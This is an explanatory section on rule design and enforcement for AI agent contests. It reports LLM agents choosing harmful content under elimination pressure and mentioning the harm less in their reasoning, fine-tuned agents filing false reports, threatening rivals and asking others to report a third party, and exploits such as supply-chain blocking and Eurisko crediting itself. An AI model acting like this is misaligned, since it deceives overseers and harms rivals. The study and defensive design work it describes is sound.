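A follow-up experiment separated the parts of the prompt. It used GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B on the same 33 events:

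| Change to the prompt | Change in harmful choices, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to maximise karma aggressively | −2.0 | −12.2 to +8.2 |
| Threatening language alone | −3.0 | −10.1 to +3.0 |
| Higher target, no elimination | −1.0 | −10.2 to +8.2 |
| Elimination rule in calm language | +9.2 | +1.0 to +17.3 |
| Aggressive wording on top of the elimination rule | +2.0 | −7.1 to +11.1 |

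Only the elimination rule had a clear effect. The intervals are wide, so the other changes may have had effects too small for the experiment to detect. The size of the elimination effect is also uncertain. In a separate test with the same three models, adding the rule raised harmful choices by 20 points, but adding a losing history as well lowered them by 15 points. Still, this is the best evidence here that an elimination rule by itself can change how language models behave. An organiser who cuts agents only to save computing time could tell the developers about the rule and leave it out of the agents' prompts.

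The effect may have little to do with the agent's own survival. When the same three models advised a client under similar pressure, they recommended harmful memes 9.1 points more often than they had chosen them for themselves. The models may treat an elimination rule as a sign that risk is warranted, whoever bears it.

All ten models also played a tournament, in which they could see one another's karma and lost some of their earnings if they chose the same community or meme as a rival. The table lists the models in finishing order, with each model's share of harmful choices in each condition.

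| Model | Normal | Survival | Tournament | Final karma in tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 31% | 58% | 22% | 74,309 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39% | 61% | 22% | 71,752 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 44% | 23% | 68,781 |
| Mistral Large | 38% | 55% | 50% | 54,465 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26% | 45% | 29% | 53,231 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 31% | 38% | 29% | 52,913 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 57% | 63% | 51,886 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 45% | 46% | 50,827 |
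| Gemma3-12B | 79% | 90% | 88% | 39,939 |
| Gemma3-27B | 72% | 85% | 92% | 32,465 |

The three models that made the fewest harmful choices took the top three places, and the two that made the most came last. Qwen3-235B won the tournament even though its behaviour had worsened more than any other model's in the survival condition.

The safer agents won largely because of how the researchers set the payoffs. At a 30% removal rate, the best harmful meme earned on average about half as much as the best funny one, and it was the worse choice in all 98 events. A contest that rewards harm, as sales and votes rewarded deception in the experiments described earlier, could easily produce the opposite ranking.

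"Harmful" is also a broad label here. The researchers manually reviewed 380 of the choices labeled harmful and judged 152 to be genuinely harmful and 228 to be merely edgy.

Sakib and colleagues also report that agents became less open about harm under pressure. GPT-5.1 mentioned a risk or harm every time it chose a harmful meme in the normal condition, but only 43% of the time in the survival condition. The measure counts words such as "offensive", "risky" and "banned" in part of the agent's written reasoning, and it agreed only moderately with language-model judges. It is suggestive, but not reliable enough for an organiser to decide which agents are hiding something.

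The paper's claim that removing posts fails to deter agents is weaker than it appears, because agents that post more harmful memes also lose more posts. In the tournament, agents chose a harmful meme 63.3% of the time after losing a post and 34.5% of the time after a round without a removal. A gap like this can arise even if removals have no effect on what agents choose. If one agent always posts harmful memes and another never does, only the first loses posts for being harmful, so a harmful choice follows every such removal.

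Changing the stated removal rate while keeping the penalty the same provides better evidence than the experiments in the previous section, which didn't do this. When the rate rose from 30% to 50%, harmful choices went from 30.3% to 36.4% with a neutral prompt and from 40.4% to 42.6% under full pressure, though both increases could be due to chance. When the rate dropped to 20% for four of the models, harmful choices barely changed in the normal condition but rose by 8 to 17 percentage points in the survival condition.

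An agent that knew the payoffs would have avoided harmful memes at all three removal rates. These agents had to guess what each meme would earn, and may have badly overestimated the harmful ones. If so, publishing what harmful memes earn might discourage them more than a higher removal rate would.

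## Deciding whom to exclude

Every removal also benefits the agents that stay. If five agents share a purse of 100 equally, each gets 20, and removing one raises the others' shares to 25. An agent can therefore profit from a rival's removal whether or not the rival has broken a rule.

An early case comes from evolutionary computation, where a program generates many variants of a solution and keeps copying the ones that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, describes a tic-tac-toe contest on an unlimited board in which one evolved player made moves extremely far from the rest of the game. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant squares, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited. The training program kept variants that made such moves because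 they won more often, and the player needed no information about why the moves worked.

Making an agent forfeit if it crashes is a normal rule, and the microRTS contest mentioned earlier has one. The rule is reasonable when the agent's own code is at fault, but it also lets an agent win by crashing its opponent. Organisers who use it should limit what agents can send one another, for instance by rejecting moves beyond a set distance, and should find out what caused a crash before awarding the win.

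### When competitors report one another

An agent can also try to get a rival removed by accusing it. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this in three simulated competitions between language models:

| | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 16 to 64 | 16 to 64 | 4 to 20 |
| Task in each round | Write a post advertising a product | Answer the same request as one opponent | Choose how many fish to take from a shared lake, up to 100 |
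| Reward | Votes from 64 simulated users | 1 for winning a vote of five simulated users | Fish caught |
| Source of the rules | Meta's advertising policies | OpenAI's usage policies and terms | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

Each competition lasted up to 15 rounds. The prompt stated the rules and invited agents to report anyone who broke them, with a written reason. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run.

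Half the agents in each run were bad by design. Some were copies of the model Qwen3-Next-80B that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on bad advice and insecure code. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. The other bad agents each had one of three prompts. The mildest told the agent to win at all costs, another hinted that it could use the enforcement system to get rid of rivals, and the third told it outright to file reports for that purpose. Pairing each of the three competitions with each of the four kinds of bad agent gave 12 settings.

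In the simplest version, any report removed its target immediately. With fine-tuned bad agents, this rule removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot competitions. The bad agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the good agents, although their training had not involved reports or competition. One wrote in its reasoning that "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few sent private messages threatening rivals or asking other agents to report a third party.

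A repeat of the experiment with another model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same pattern. In the marketing competition, increasing the bad training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples also led to more false reports.

### Why the fishery was different

The fine-tuned agents' reports in the fishery were mostly accurate, and Ye and Steinhardt think this is because accurate reports served the agents' own interests there. Removing any rival in marketing frees some votes for everyone else, but the choice of target matters more in the fishery. By the paper's formula, the lake can replace at most 225 fish a round, and an agent that catches the maximum of 100 takes nearly half of that. Removing it saves five times as many fish as removing an agent that catches 20. Heavy fishing also breaks the rules, so the rival whose removal would benefit an agent most is usually one it can accurately report.

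The agents also had better evidence in the fishery, where they could see everyone's catch, than in the chatbot competition, where they saw only their last opponent's answer. But a lack of evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the good agents in the chatbot competition had the same limited view and still filed a smaller share of false reports. Agents in the fishery were also no more likely to pick a rule-breaker by chance, because the researchers' judge flagged similar shares of agents in the sampled transcripts, 55% in the fishery and 56% in the chatbot competition.

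Self-interest is a weaker explanation in the chatbot competition than in the marketing one. A chatbot agent meets one opponent at a time, so removing a rival of average strength doesn't raise its expected reward. Removing one can still raise its place on the leaderboard, and one sentence in the prompt told agents to think about both their standing and whether their last opponent deserved a report. The researchers had added that sentence because agents rarely reported anyone in trial runs. It may have encouraged some agents to use reports to move up the leaderboard.

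An agent that weighed the benefits closely would also consider how many rivals it had, because removing one helps less in a larger group. Removing one of 16 advertisers raises the average vote from 4 to about 4.3, while removing one of 64 raises it only from 1 to 1.02. The rate of false reports stayed roughly the same as the group grew. This is still consistent with self-interest, because reporting had no downside and even a tiny gain could justify it.

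In the fishery, even bad agents given the mildest prompt filed false reports far more often than the fine-tuned agents, and these reports removed most of the group within three rounds. The prompt didn't mention reporting, but it told agents to ignore ethics and said their rivals would be eliminated. So an organiser can't rely on a competition's structure to keep reports honest if some developers give their agents instructions like these.

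### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five methods. Each relies on voluntary reports and punishes breaches by removal.

1. **Remove on report.** Any report removes its target.
2. **Check first.** A small language model reads the target's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. The system removes the target only if the model finds a clear breach.
3. **Remove false reporters.** The system checks each report, and removes the reporter if the check fails.
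4. **Weight reports by reputation.** Each agent has a reputation based on its past reports. A report adds that reputation to a suspicion score for the target, and the system checks the target only when the score is high enough.
5. **Escalate the cost of false reports.** This works like the fourth method, but each new false report lowers the reporter's reputation by more than the last.

Checking alone leaves a false reporter free to try again in the next round. Removing false reporters prevents this but can also discourage accurate reports. Suppose the five agents sharing a purse of 100 points each round have ten rounds left. Each expects 200 points, and getting a rival removed is worth another 50. If failed reports carry no penalty, a false report is worth filing however unlikely it is to succeed. If a failed report gets the reporter removed, an agent gains on average from reporting only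 when the chance of success is above 80%, where 0.8 × 50 = 0.2 × 200. This should stop most false reports from agents that make the calculation, but it also discourages accurate reports unless the checker recognises more than 80% of real breaches.

The reputation methods avoid this because a failed report costs the reporter influence, not its place. Under simple weighting, an agent with *v* confirmed reports and *f* rejected ones has the reputation

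ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent therefore starts at 2/3. With escalation, the first false report counts *k* times, the second 2*k* times, and so on:

ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

The researchers set *k* to 3. Two false reports then add 3 + 6 = 9 to the bottom of the fraction, which gives 2/12, or 0.17. Under simple weighting they add only 2, which gives 2/5, or 0.40. The table also shows how many confirmed reports an agent would need to get back to 2/3:

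| False reports | Reputation, simple weighting | Confirmed reports to recover | Reputation, escalation | Confirmed reports to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

The system checks a target once its suspicion score reaches 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. An agent that has made two false reports would have to report the same target twice under simple weighting, or four times with escalation, unless other agents also reported it. After the check, the target's score returns to zero, and every agent that contributed to that score gains or loses reputation.

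Escalation is meant to stop agents from hiding false reports among accurate ones. An agent that files 30 reports can include ten false ones under simple weighting, but only two under escalation, and still have a reputation of at least 2/3. Over time, however, escalation also harms honest agents. If the checker rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reputation falls below 2/3 after about 120 reports, compared with 0.94 under simple weighting. This hardly matters in a contest of 15 rounds, but in a league that runs for years, the organiser should let old rejections expire.

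### What the comparison found

To score each method, the researchers tracked the share of rule-breakers and the share of rule-keepers it had removed by each round. They then compared the trade-off between the two with that of random removal. A score of 1 means the method did no better than random removal, and higher scores are better.

| Setting | Remove on report | Check first | Remove false reporters | Weight by reputation | Escalate |
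|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hint to misuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
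| Chatbots, hint to misuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint to misuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

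Escalation came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. In the other setting, marketing with agents told to win, it came third behind two methods with almost the same score.

Removing false reporters came first more often than escalation, in five settings compared with four. In all five of its settings, the bad agents' prompts encouraged them to misuse reports, and they filed so many false ones that the system could quickly remove them. But this method also had the worst score in the table, 0.72, in the chatbot competition with fine-tuned agents, where it did worse than random removal. Ye and Steinhardt attribute its errors to good agents that sometimes file mistaken reports and to a checker that sometimes rejects accurate ones.

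Small differences in the table mean little. In a further test with the same settings but half as many runs, escalation scored 3.40 instead of 2.76 in marketing with fine-tuned agents, and 3.13 instead of 3.93 in the chatbot competition with agents told to win. The most reliable findings are that even a weak checker is better than none, and that removing false reporters is risky when the organiser doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect. Escalation is safer in that case. It used between 63% and 171% as much checking as the check-first method, and used less in eight settings.

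### Limits of the simulations

In the simulations, each agent is built to be either good or bad, and half are bad. Most contests probably have a smaller share of rule-breakers, which makes wrongful removals a bigger problem. Suppose a method removes 60% of rule-breakers and 20% of rule-keepers. In a group of 100 with 50 rule-breakers, it removes 30 of them and 10 rule-keepers, so a quarter of its removals are wrong. With only five rule-breakers, it removes three of them and 19 rule-keepers, so 86% are wrong. The 86% figure is probably too high, because fewer rule-breakers should also mean fewer false reports, but a method that works in the simulations could still be unacceptable in a mostly honest contest.

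Language models also judged which agents had broken the rules. For the final scores, GPT-5-mini labelled an agent a rule-breaker if it found at least one clear breach in the run. A more expensive judge agreed with it on 81% to 89% of agents, and most of the disagreements were breaches that GPT-5-mini had missed. Some removals counted as wrongful in the results may therefore have been correct. The small checker used during the runs received only the agents' actions, while GPT-5-mini also received their reasoning.

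Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could attack the checker itself, but their experiments didn't include such attacks. One obvious way to do this is through the written reason in a report, which the checker reads before deciding. An organiser could withhold the reason from the checker, but the reason helps the checker find the breach.

The experiments also provide little evidence about deterrence. No agent received further training after a sanction, and the reporting instructions mentioned a possible ban for the target but no penalty for false reports. Agents could see which rivals the system had banned, but not why. An agent therefore had no direct way to learn that a false report could get it removed or damage its reputation. The improvements came from removing bad agents and filtering out their reports. Agents that trained under escalation, or read a description of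 it, might file fewer false reports, or learn to file false reports that the checker accepts.

An organiser can also reduce the incentive to file false reports. In the two-group tournament described earlier, the organiser could let agents report only members of the other group, whose removal doesn't improve the reporting agent's ranking. Ye and Steinhardt suggest giving less weight to reports against direct rivals and requiring agents to review a randomly chosen competitor occasionally. Ignoring reports altogether would be a mistake, as the DeepMind experiment showed, where complaints went unread.

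### The Rybka disqualification

A report can start an investigation, but the organiser still has to prove the breach and choose a penalty. In computer chess, the best-known dispute over these decisions concerns Rybka, a program by Vasik Rajlich that won the World Computer Chess Championship every year from 2007 to 2010.

In June 2011, the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which ran the championship, found that Rajlich had plagiarised two other programs, Crafty and Fruit. Levy (2011), the association's president, announced the verdict in *Rybka Disqualified and Banned from World Computer Chess Championships*. The rules required each entry to be its developers' original work, and developers had to name the source of any game-playing code they used or adapted from others. The ICGA's executive voted 5–0 that Rajlich had broken this rule in all five championships from 2006 to 2010.

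It disqualified him from those championships, annulled his four titles, banned him for life and demanded that he return his trophies and prize money. The other entrants moved up, which made seven rival programs champions or joint champions.

Rajlich denied the charge in a short email. He wrote that Rybka contained no game-playing code written by others apart from standard exceptions, and that the phrase "derived from" was vague and did not apply to his program. According to Levy, he offered no other defence despite repeated invitations.

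The investigators had to work without Rybka's source code. Boing Boing (2012) reports that they disassembled the finished program, translating it into low-level instructions that a person can read, and that no member of the panel believed Rajlich innocent. But it also points out that programmers working on such a narrow set of problems can hardly avoid following the leader. Two strong chess programs are therefore likely to be similar in some ways, and investigators need to show that the similarity goes beyond what independent work would produce.

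Some of the ICGA's reasoning was weak. Levy wrote that Rajlich clearly knew he was in the wrong, "since he has repeatedly denied plagiarizing the work of other programmers". An innocent developer would also have denied it, so the denials are not evidence that Rajlich knew he was in the wrong.

The finding for the later championships also had less support than the verdict implies. According to ChessBase's *ICGA/Rybka controversy*, an interview with Levy, the ICGA hadn't extensively analysed newer versions of Rybka. It considered the case proved for 2006 and 2007, and reasoned that it would have excluded the later versions if it had discovered the breach sooner. That reasoning may justify annulling the later titles, but it doesn't establish that the later programs contained copied code.

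Many of the people who judged or discussed the case had a stake in it. Robert Hyatt, one of the three members of the secretariat that wrote the investigation report, was the author of Crafty. *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions* also presents the allegations as true, but Levy is one of its co-authors. On the other side, *Controversy over Rybka's disqualification and ban (UPDATE)* reports that the computer scientist Søren Riis published a long defence of Rajlich through ChessBase, which sold Rybka. A reader quoted in ChessBase's *Feedback on the ICGA/Rybka disqualification scandal* points out that Riis was also a moderator on the Rybka forum. Ed Schröder, a former champion who also defended Rajlich, is harder to dismiss because he was among the programmers who first asked for the investigation. He later asked the ICGA to remove his own titles in protest.

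### What the ethics commission decided

Rajlich and Chris Whittington complained to FIDE, the international chess federation. FIDE's Ethics Commission first asked for more information, then accepted the case in a decision quoted in Chess for All Ages' *Ethics and Cheating* (2013). The commission ruled in 2014, but the parties seem to have received the ruling only in 2015, almost four years after the ban. They were allowed to quote from it but not to publish it in full, so the public knows it mainly from extracts.

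The commission found that the ICGA had violated FIDE's ethics code by imposing a lifetime ban "in absence of a clear statutory basis and without sufficient procedural guarantees". It gave the ICGA a warning and invited it to change its statutes. The main extract from the decision appears in Chess for All Ages' *The Rybka* (2015).

Other extracts favour the ICGA. *FIDE Ethics Commission ruling on ICGA/Rybka complaint*, a TalkChess forum discussion, quotes the commission as finding no evidence that the ICGA's executive had been partial, and dismissing that part of the complaint. Participants also say the commission declined to review how the ICGA had applied its tournament rules. If so, the ruling did not decide whether Rajlich had plagiarised.

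The rule that Levy quotes allowed the tournament director to declare a close copy invalid but didn't mention a ban of any length, which makes the objection to the ban easy to understand. In another post in the same discussion, a participant who defended the ICGA says its rules listed no lifetime ban and FIDE's own limit was three years. He also says the commission asked the ICGA to reconsider the ban but did not order it to.

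A contest organiser can publish a range of penalties for each breach before the contest opens. The penalties should cover both past results and future entry, and the organiser should state whether a ban applies to one agent, to every agent built on the same model, or to the developer. Otherwise, it has to decide these matters after it knows who stands to lose.

### Evidence, proportion and appeal

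The Ethics Commission's June 2014 general report to FIDE's members discusses how to judge cheating by human players, and much of it applies equally to AI contests. FIDE (2014) asks for more certainty than a balance of probability but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The commission also rejected a proposal to convict players on statistics alone. It wanted statistics to guide investigations.

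In an AI contest, unusually high scores or close similarity to a known program would be reasons to investigate. Logs, source code and repeated runs could then supply further evidence, most of which the organiser can collect before any dispute starts. If developers deposit their source code when they enter, nobody has to reverse-engineer a program years later. For a language-model agent, the organiser can save the prompt, the tool calls and every file the agent opened, then rerun the match without any suspicious file.

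An organiser needs more certainty before imposing a penalty that would do more harm if it were mistaken. Suppose that leaving a cheating agent in place does 20 points of harm to the contest, and that either banning the agent or restoring its earlier code (a rollback) would end that harm. If wrongly banning an honest agent does 100 points of harm, a ban is worthwhile only when the probability of a breach is above 100/120, or 83%. If a mistaken rollback does 5 points of harm, the threshold is 5/25, or 20%. An organiser can therefore roll back an agent on fairly weak evidence while gathering enough to decide on a ban.

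The commission also wanted penalties to be proportionate across offences, with lighter ones for first breaches, and it supported suspensions of up to 15 years for repeated cheating. It proposed punishing unjustified accusations too. This is similar to removing false reporters and could have the same fault if it punishes honest mistakes. FIDE's more recent sanction of the grandmaster Vladimir Kramnik, over how he had made allegations public, shows one way to limit the damage. The penalty included a two-year ban, but the second year applies only if he commits another breach during a three-year probation, and he had 21 days to appeal.

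To keep decisions fair, the 2014 report recommends that one body investigate and another judge. It also accepts that the appearance of bias can be enough for a judge to step aside, but that belonging to the same organisation as one of the parties is not. By that standard, someone whose program the accused allegedly copied could give evidence but shouldn't help write the investigators' report, and a developer whose agent would inherit the title shouldn't vote on the verdict.

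Appeals let some cheats back in, but they can still make bans a better deterrent by reversing false exclusions, which weaken the deterrent. In the earlier example, an agent earns 10 points a round with a discount factor of 0.9 and can gain 20 by cheating. If the organiser catches 25% of cheats and wrongly removes 5% of honest agents each round, cheating has an expected gain of 15 points and an expected loss of about 14, so the agent does better by cheating. If quick appeals then reverse 80% of the wrongful bans and 10% of the correct ones, the expected gain rises to 15.5 points but the expected loss rises to about 20, so the agent does better by keeping the rules.

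Exclusion decisions are difficult to make both quickly and fairly. The commission called long proceedings a major problem, partly because its members were unpaid and had no staff. But it opposed letting the accused win automatically if there was no judgment by the 76th day, because a good lawyer could raise enough objections to delay the judgment past that date. It preferred fast investigations and somewhat slower judgments. An AI contest can do the same by saving the evidence at once, marking the result as provisional and withholding the prize until someone who took no part in the first decision has heard the appeal.

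## Testing the rules before relying on them

An appeal can undo a mistaken ban, but a badly designed rule is harder to fix once developers have built their agents around it. It is cheaper to find out beforehand what the rules reward, by having agents try to exploit them in a private copy of the contest. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the strategies an agent might use. Besides honest play, include cheating, cheating and hiding it, stalling, harming rivals and filing false reports.
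2. Build or prompt an agent for each strategy, and play them against each other in different mixes, such as five honest agents and one cheat, then four and two.
3. Record each strategy's average reward in each mix, after any penalties. This is the payoff table.
4. Find the stable mixes, which are the Nash equilibria of the table.
5. Train or prompt new agents to beat the stable mixes. If one succeeds, add its strategy to the list and go back to step 2.
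6. Change a rule and repeat.

Researchers call the analysis of simulated payoff tables empirical game theory. Using it to choose the rules is empirical mechanism design.

### A worked example

Suppose the agents in a large league meet in random pairs. Simulations give these average rewards per match, before any penalty:

| | Against an honest agent | Against an exploiting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 50 | 30 |
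| Exploiting agent | 70 | 20 |

The exploit works well against honest agents but badly when both sides use it. If a share *x* of the league exploits, an honest agent averages 50 − 20*x* and an exploiting agent averages 70 − 50*x*. These averages are equal when *x* is two-thirds, so the stable mix is two-thirds exploiting agents and one-third honest ones.

Now the organiser catches a quarter of the exploits and deducts a fine each time. A larger fine moves the stable mix:

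| Fine | Average loss per exploit | Share of agents that exploit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67% | 37 |
| 20 | 5 | 50% | 40 |
| 40 | 10 | 33% | 43 |
| 80 | 20 | 0% | 50 |

A fine of 80 may not be enough if agents learn to hide the exploit. Suppose a new agent learns to do this in step 5, and that hiding it takes 4 points of effort and halves the chance of detection. Against an honest opponent, this agent averages 70 − 4 − 10 = 56, which is better than honest play, and the league settles with 20% of agents exploiting in secret. The organiser would need a fine of 128 to bring that share back to zero.

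The payoffs in a real table are estimates. If each could be wrong by up to 1 point, an agent that seems to have nothing to gain from switching might gain up to 2, because its current strategy may look 1 point too good and the alternative 1 point too bad. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, 2021) covers guarantees of this kind. Precise estimates can also require many matches. If rewards have a standard deviation of 40 points across matches, it takes 1,600 matches to bring the standard error of one entry down to 1 point.

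### The rush to buy on the first day

Researchers used this method to explain why a rule change had failed in the supply-chain game of the Trading Agent Competition, an annual research contest. In each game, six agents run companies for 220 simulated days, buying components from eight suppliers, assembling PCs, and selling them to customers. Each agent's score is its total profit, and stock left over at the end counts for nothing.

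In the first tournament, in 2003, suppliers set prices by their spare capacity, so components were cheapest on the first day, at half the base price. Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues report in *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament* that an agent called TacTex asked every supplier for 8,000 of each component at the start of its first qualifying game. By the second seeding round, most agents were ordering heavily on the first day, before anyone knew how many PCs customers would want. This made sense for each agent, but when demand was low they all had too much stock and cut their prices to sell it.

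Before the second semifinal, Estelle and colleagues gave their own entry, Deep Maize, a way to block the other agents. On the first day, it asked each supplier for 85,000 units of each component, about 170 days' worth of capacity. The supplier reserved that capacity until the next day, so agents later in the queue got useless offers. Deep Maize then accepted only the part of the order that the supplier could deliver early.

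The organisers had foreseen this trick, and their rules gave agents that refused offers a lower priority in future requests. But most agents did their important buying on the first day, so a lower priority afterwards did little harm to Deep Maize. Deep Maize's continuation value with the suppliers was too small to meet the deterrence condition.

Agents in the semifinal heat with Deep Maize made an average profit of $7.0 million, while those in the other heat lost an average of $17.5 million. Different agents played in the two heats, so Estelle and colleagues ran a controlled test. They made two versions of Deep Maize, one that ordered aggressively on the first day and one that treated it like any other day. They then played at least 30 games with each mix of agents, with and without a blocking agent.

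| | No blocking agent | One blocking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an agent orders aggressively, in equilibrium | 82% | 3% or 99% |
| Average profit in equilibrium | −$9.6 million | $5.9 million or $7.0 million |
| Most an agent could gain by switching, in any mix | $10.6 million | $1.0 million |

Without blocking, each additional aggressive agent reduced the group's total profit by about $21 million, yet most agents still did best by being aggressive. With blocking, there were two equilibria, but the choice hardly mattered. Blocking was meant to frustrate rivals, but it increased the group's total profit. A blanket ban on harming rivals would have prevented that gain.

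Each game took about an hour, so the researchers couldn't average out the luck of high or low demand by playing thousands of games. Instead, they estimated how profit rose with demand, then averaged that estimate over the known distribution of demand. An organiser can do the same with any random factor it controls, such as maps or starting positions.

### Why higher storage costs didn't stop it

For 2004, the organisers changed the suppliers' pricing formula, divided customers into segments and charged agents for storing stock. Agents kept buying heavily on the first day of the qualifying games, so the organisers raised the storage charge fivefold for the remaining rounds. Excluding games in which an agent blocked the others, first-day orders were still 14% higher than in 2003, according to Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent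 Competition*.

They then asked whether any storage charge would have worked. Each charge θ creates a different game with its own set of equilibria E(θ). If W(*s*, θ) measures how satisfied the organiser is with an outcome *s*, a cautious organiser chooses θ to solve

max over θ of [ min over *s* in E(θ) of W(*s*, θ) ].

It compares the worst equilibrium that each charge allows and selects the charge for which that equilibrium is best. The goal here was to keep first-day orders below a limit.

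The agents in the simulation were again versions of Deep Maize. Each ordered between 0 and 1.5 times a standard quantity on the first day, in steps of 0.3. Six agents with six options can form 462 mixes at each storage charge, so the researchers searched for stable ones instead of trying them all. They ran 2,670 games over six months, covering about a tenth of the possible mixes, and used three statistical methods to predict the payoffs of mixes they hadn't run.

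All the methods showed that higher storage charges reduce early buying. At a charge of 100% a year, the average in the 2004 tournament, they predicted total first-day orders of 3.0 to 4.5 standard quantities, or between a third and a half of the suppliers' capacity for the entire game. Agents in the tournament ordered slightly more, so their behaviour was close to what the rules rewarded.

The researchers wanted a total below 2.0, a level they still considered too high. They extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that a charge of 320% would achieve this. When they simulated that charge, the total was between 2.7 and 3.3, only slightly below the estimates for 200%, and agents almost always lost money. *Empirical Mechanism Design* (Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2006) concludes that no reasonable setting was likely to have worked.

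The simulations counted a mix as stable if no agent was known to gain more than $2.5 million by switching. This is a loose standard, because less than $4 million separated the top three agents in the final. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but the failure at 320% is convincing because the researchers simulated that charge directly.

The storage charge may have failed because it applied to holding components, and agents could still order on the first day and ask for delivery later. Removing the remaining price advantage of first-day orders would probably have worked better. If a penalty has little effect, organisers should check what agents still gain from the behaviour before raising the penalty again.

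The new pricing formula stopped the old blocking trick by making the partial deliveries that Deep Maize had relied on very expensive. But in the 2004 final, an agent called FreeAgent found another way to block its rivals. On the first day it bought processors like everyone else, since these made up about half the cost of a PC's components, and used its other requests to block rivals from the cheaper parts. It later paid 24% to 44% more for those parts than the other five finalists, but it won, with an average profit of $10.3 million. SouthamptonSCM, which was left with mismatched parts it couldn't assemble, lost $10.4 million.

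### Eurisko and the spaceship tournaments

Organisers who change the rules every year can end up responding to one new strategy after another. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes an early example, in which Douglas Lenat at Stanford used his program Eurisko to enter a 1981 tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player designed a fleet of warships on a budget of one trillion credits. Eurisko tested designs in about 10,000 simulated battles, while Lenat removed mistakes and encouraged promising ideas. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the result.

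Most players brought about 20 lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also had a tiny, unarmed craft that was almost impossible to hit. The idea for this craft came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived for many rounds after the rest of its fleet was gone. In its first battle, Eurisko's fleet lost 50 ships and destroyed 19 of its opponent's 20.

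A person could also find the loopholes in the rules. *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's reconstruction, reports that the runner-up had a similar fleet. It also lists three national tournaments in 1981, of which Eurisko won one, so the common description of Eurisko as that year's national champion is slightly overstated.

It also lists three national tournaments that year. Eurisko won one of them, so the common description of Eurisko as the 1981 national champion is slightly overstated.

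Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, proposed repairs to rules under which missiles weighed nothing and never ran out, some ships were statistically impossible to hit, and some games ran for 400 to 550 turns without a result. His draft limited ammunition, gave every shot at least a small chance of doing damage, and set a time limit on each turn. He had tried the changes in consolation rounds and reported an excellent reception. That is better than no test, but players in consolation rounds are already out of the running, so they have little reason to search for a new exploit or to reveal one they could use next year.

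Lenat told Johnson that the organisers changed the rules significantly for 1982 and announced the final version only a week or so before the tournament. Eurisko won again because the general principles it had learned in 1981 still applied. A copy of Housman's draft from February 1982 survives among Lenat's computer files, so he may have known about some of the proposals much earlier. How the second fleet won is less clear. *Note to Self* reports that the fleet's design could not be found, but describes it as fast and unarmoured, almost the opposite of the first.

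Eurisko did not enter in 1983. The usual explanation is that the organisers asked Lenat to stay away and threatened to end the tournaments if he won a third time. This is plausible, but Johnson's source is Lenat himself, and *Note to Self* repeats the request without citing an organiser.

### Testing with language models

Lenat needed weeks of computing and a specially written program to search for exploits. An organiser can now give a language model the rules and a copy of the contest, and tell it to raise its score by any means the software permits. BenchJack, the benchmark-attacking program described earlier, works much like this, and its cycle of attacks and patches matches steps 5 and 6 of the procedure. Ye and Steinhardt's enforcement simulations compared several rules against several kinds of bad agent, which is close to steps 2 and 3, although their agents could not adapt to each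 rule.

For trained agents, the organiser can freeze a stable mix of agents and train one newcomer against it. If the newcomer earns 8 points more than the agents it plays against, the rules leave at least 8 points to be gained. If it earns no more, training may still have missed an exploit, so the search is worth repeating with different starting points and more computing time.

An exploiter can also game the test, so its successes need checking. Johnson reports that one of Eurisko's rules of thumb kept rising in value although it did nothing useful. The rule had been finding the most valuable new ideas and listing itself as their creator.

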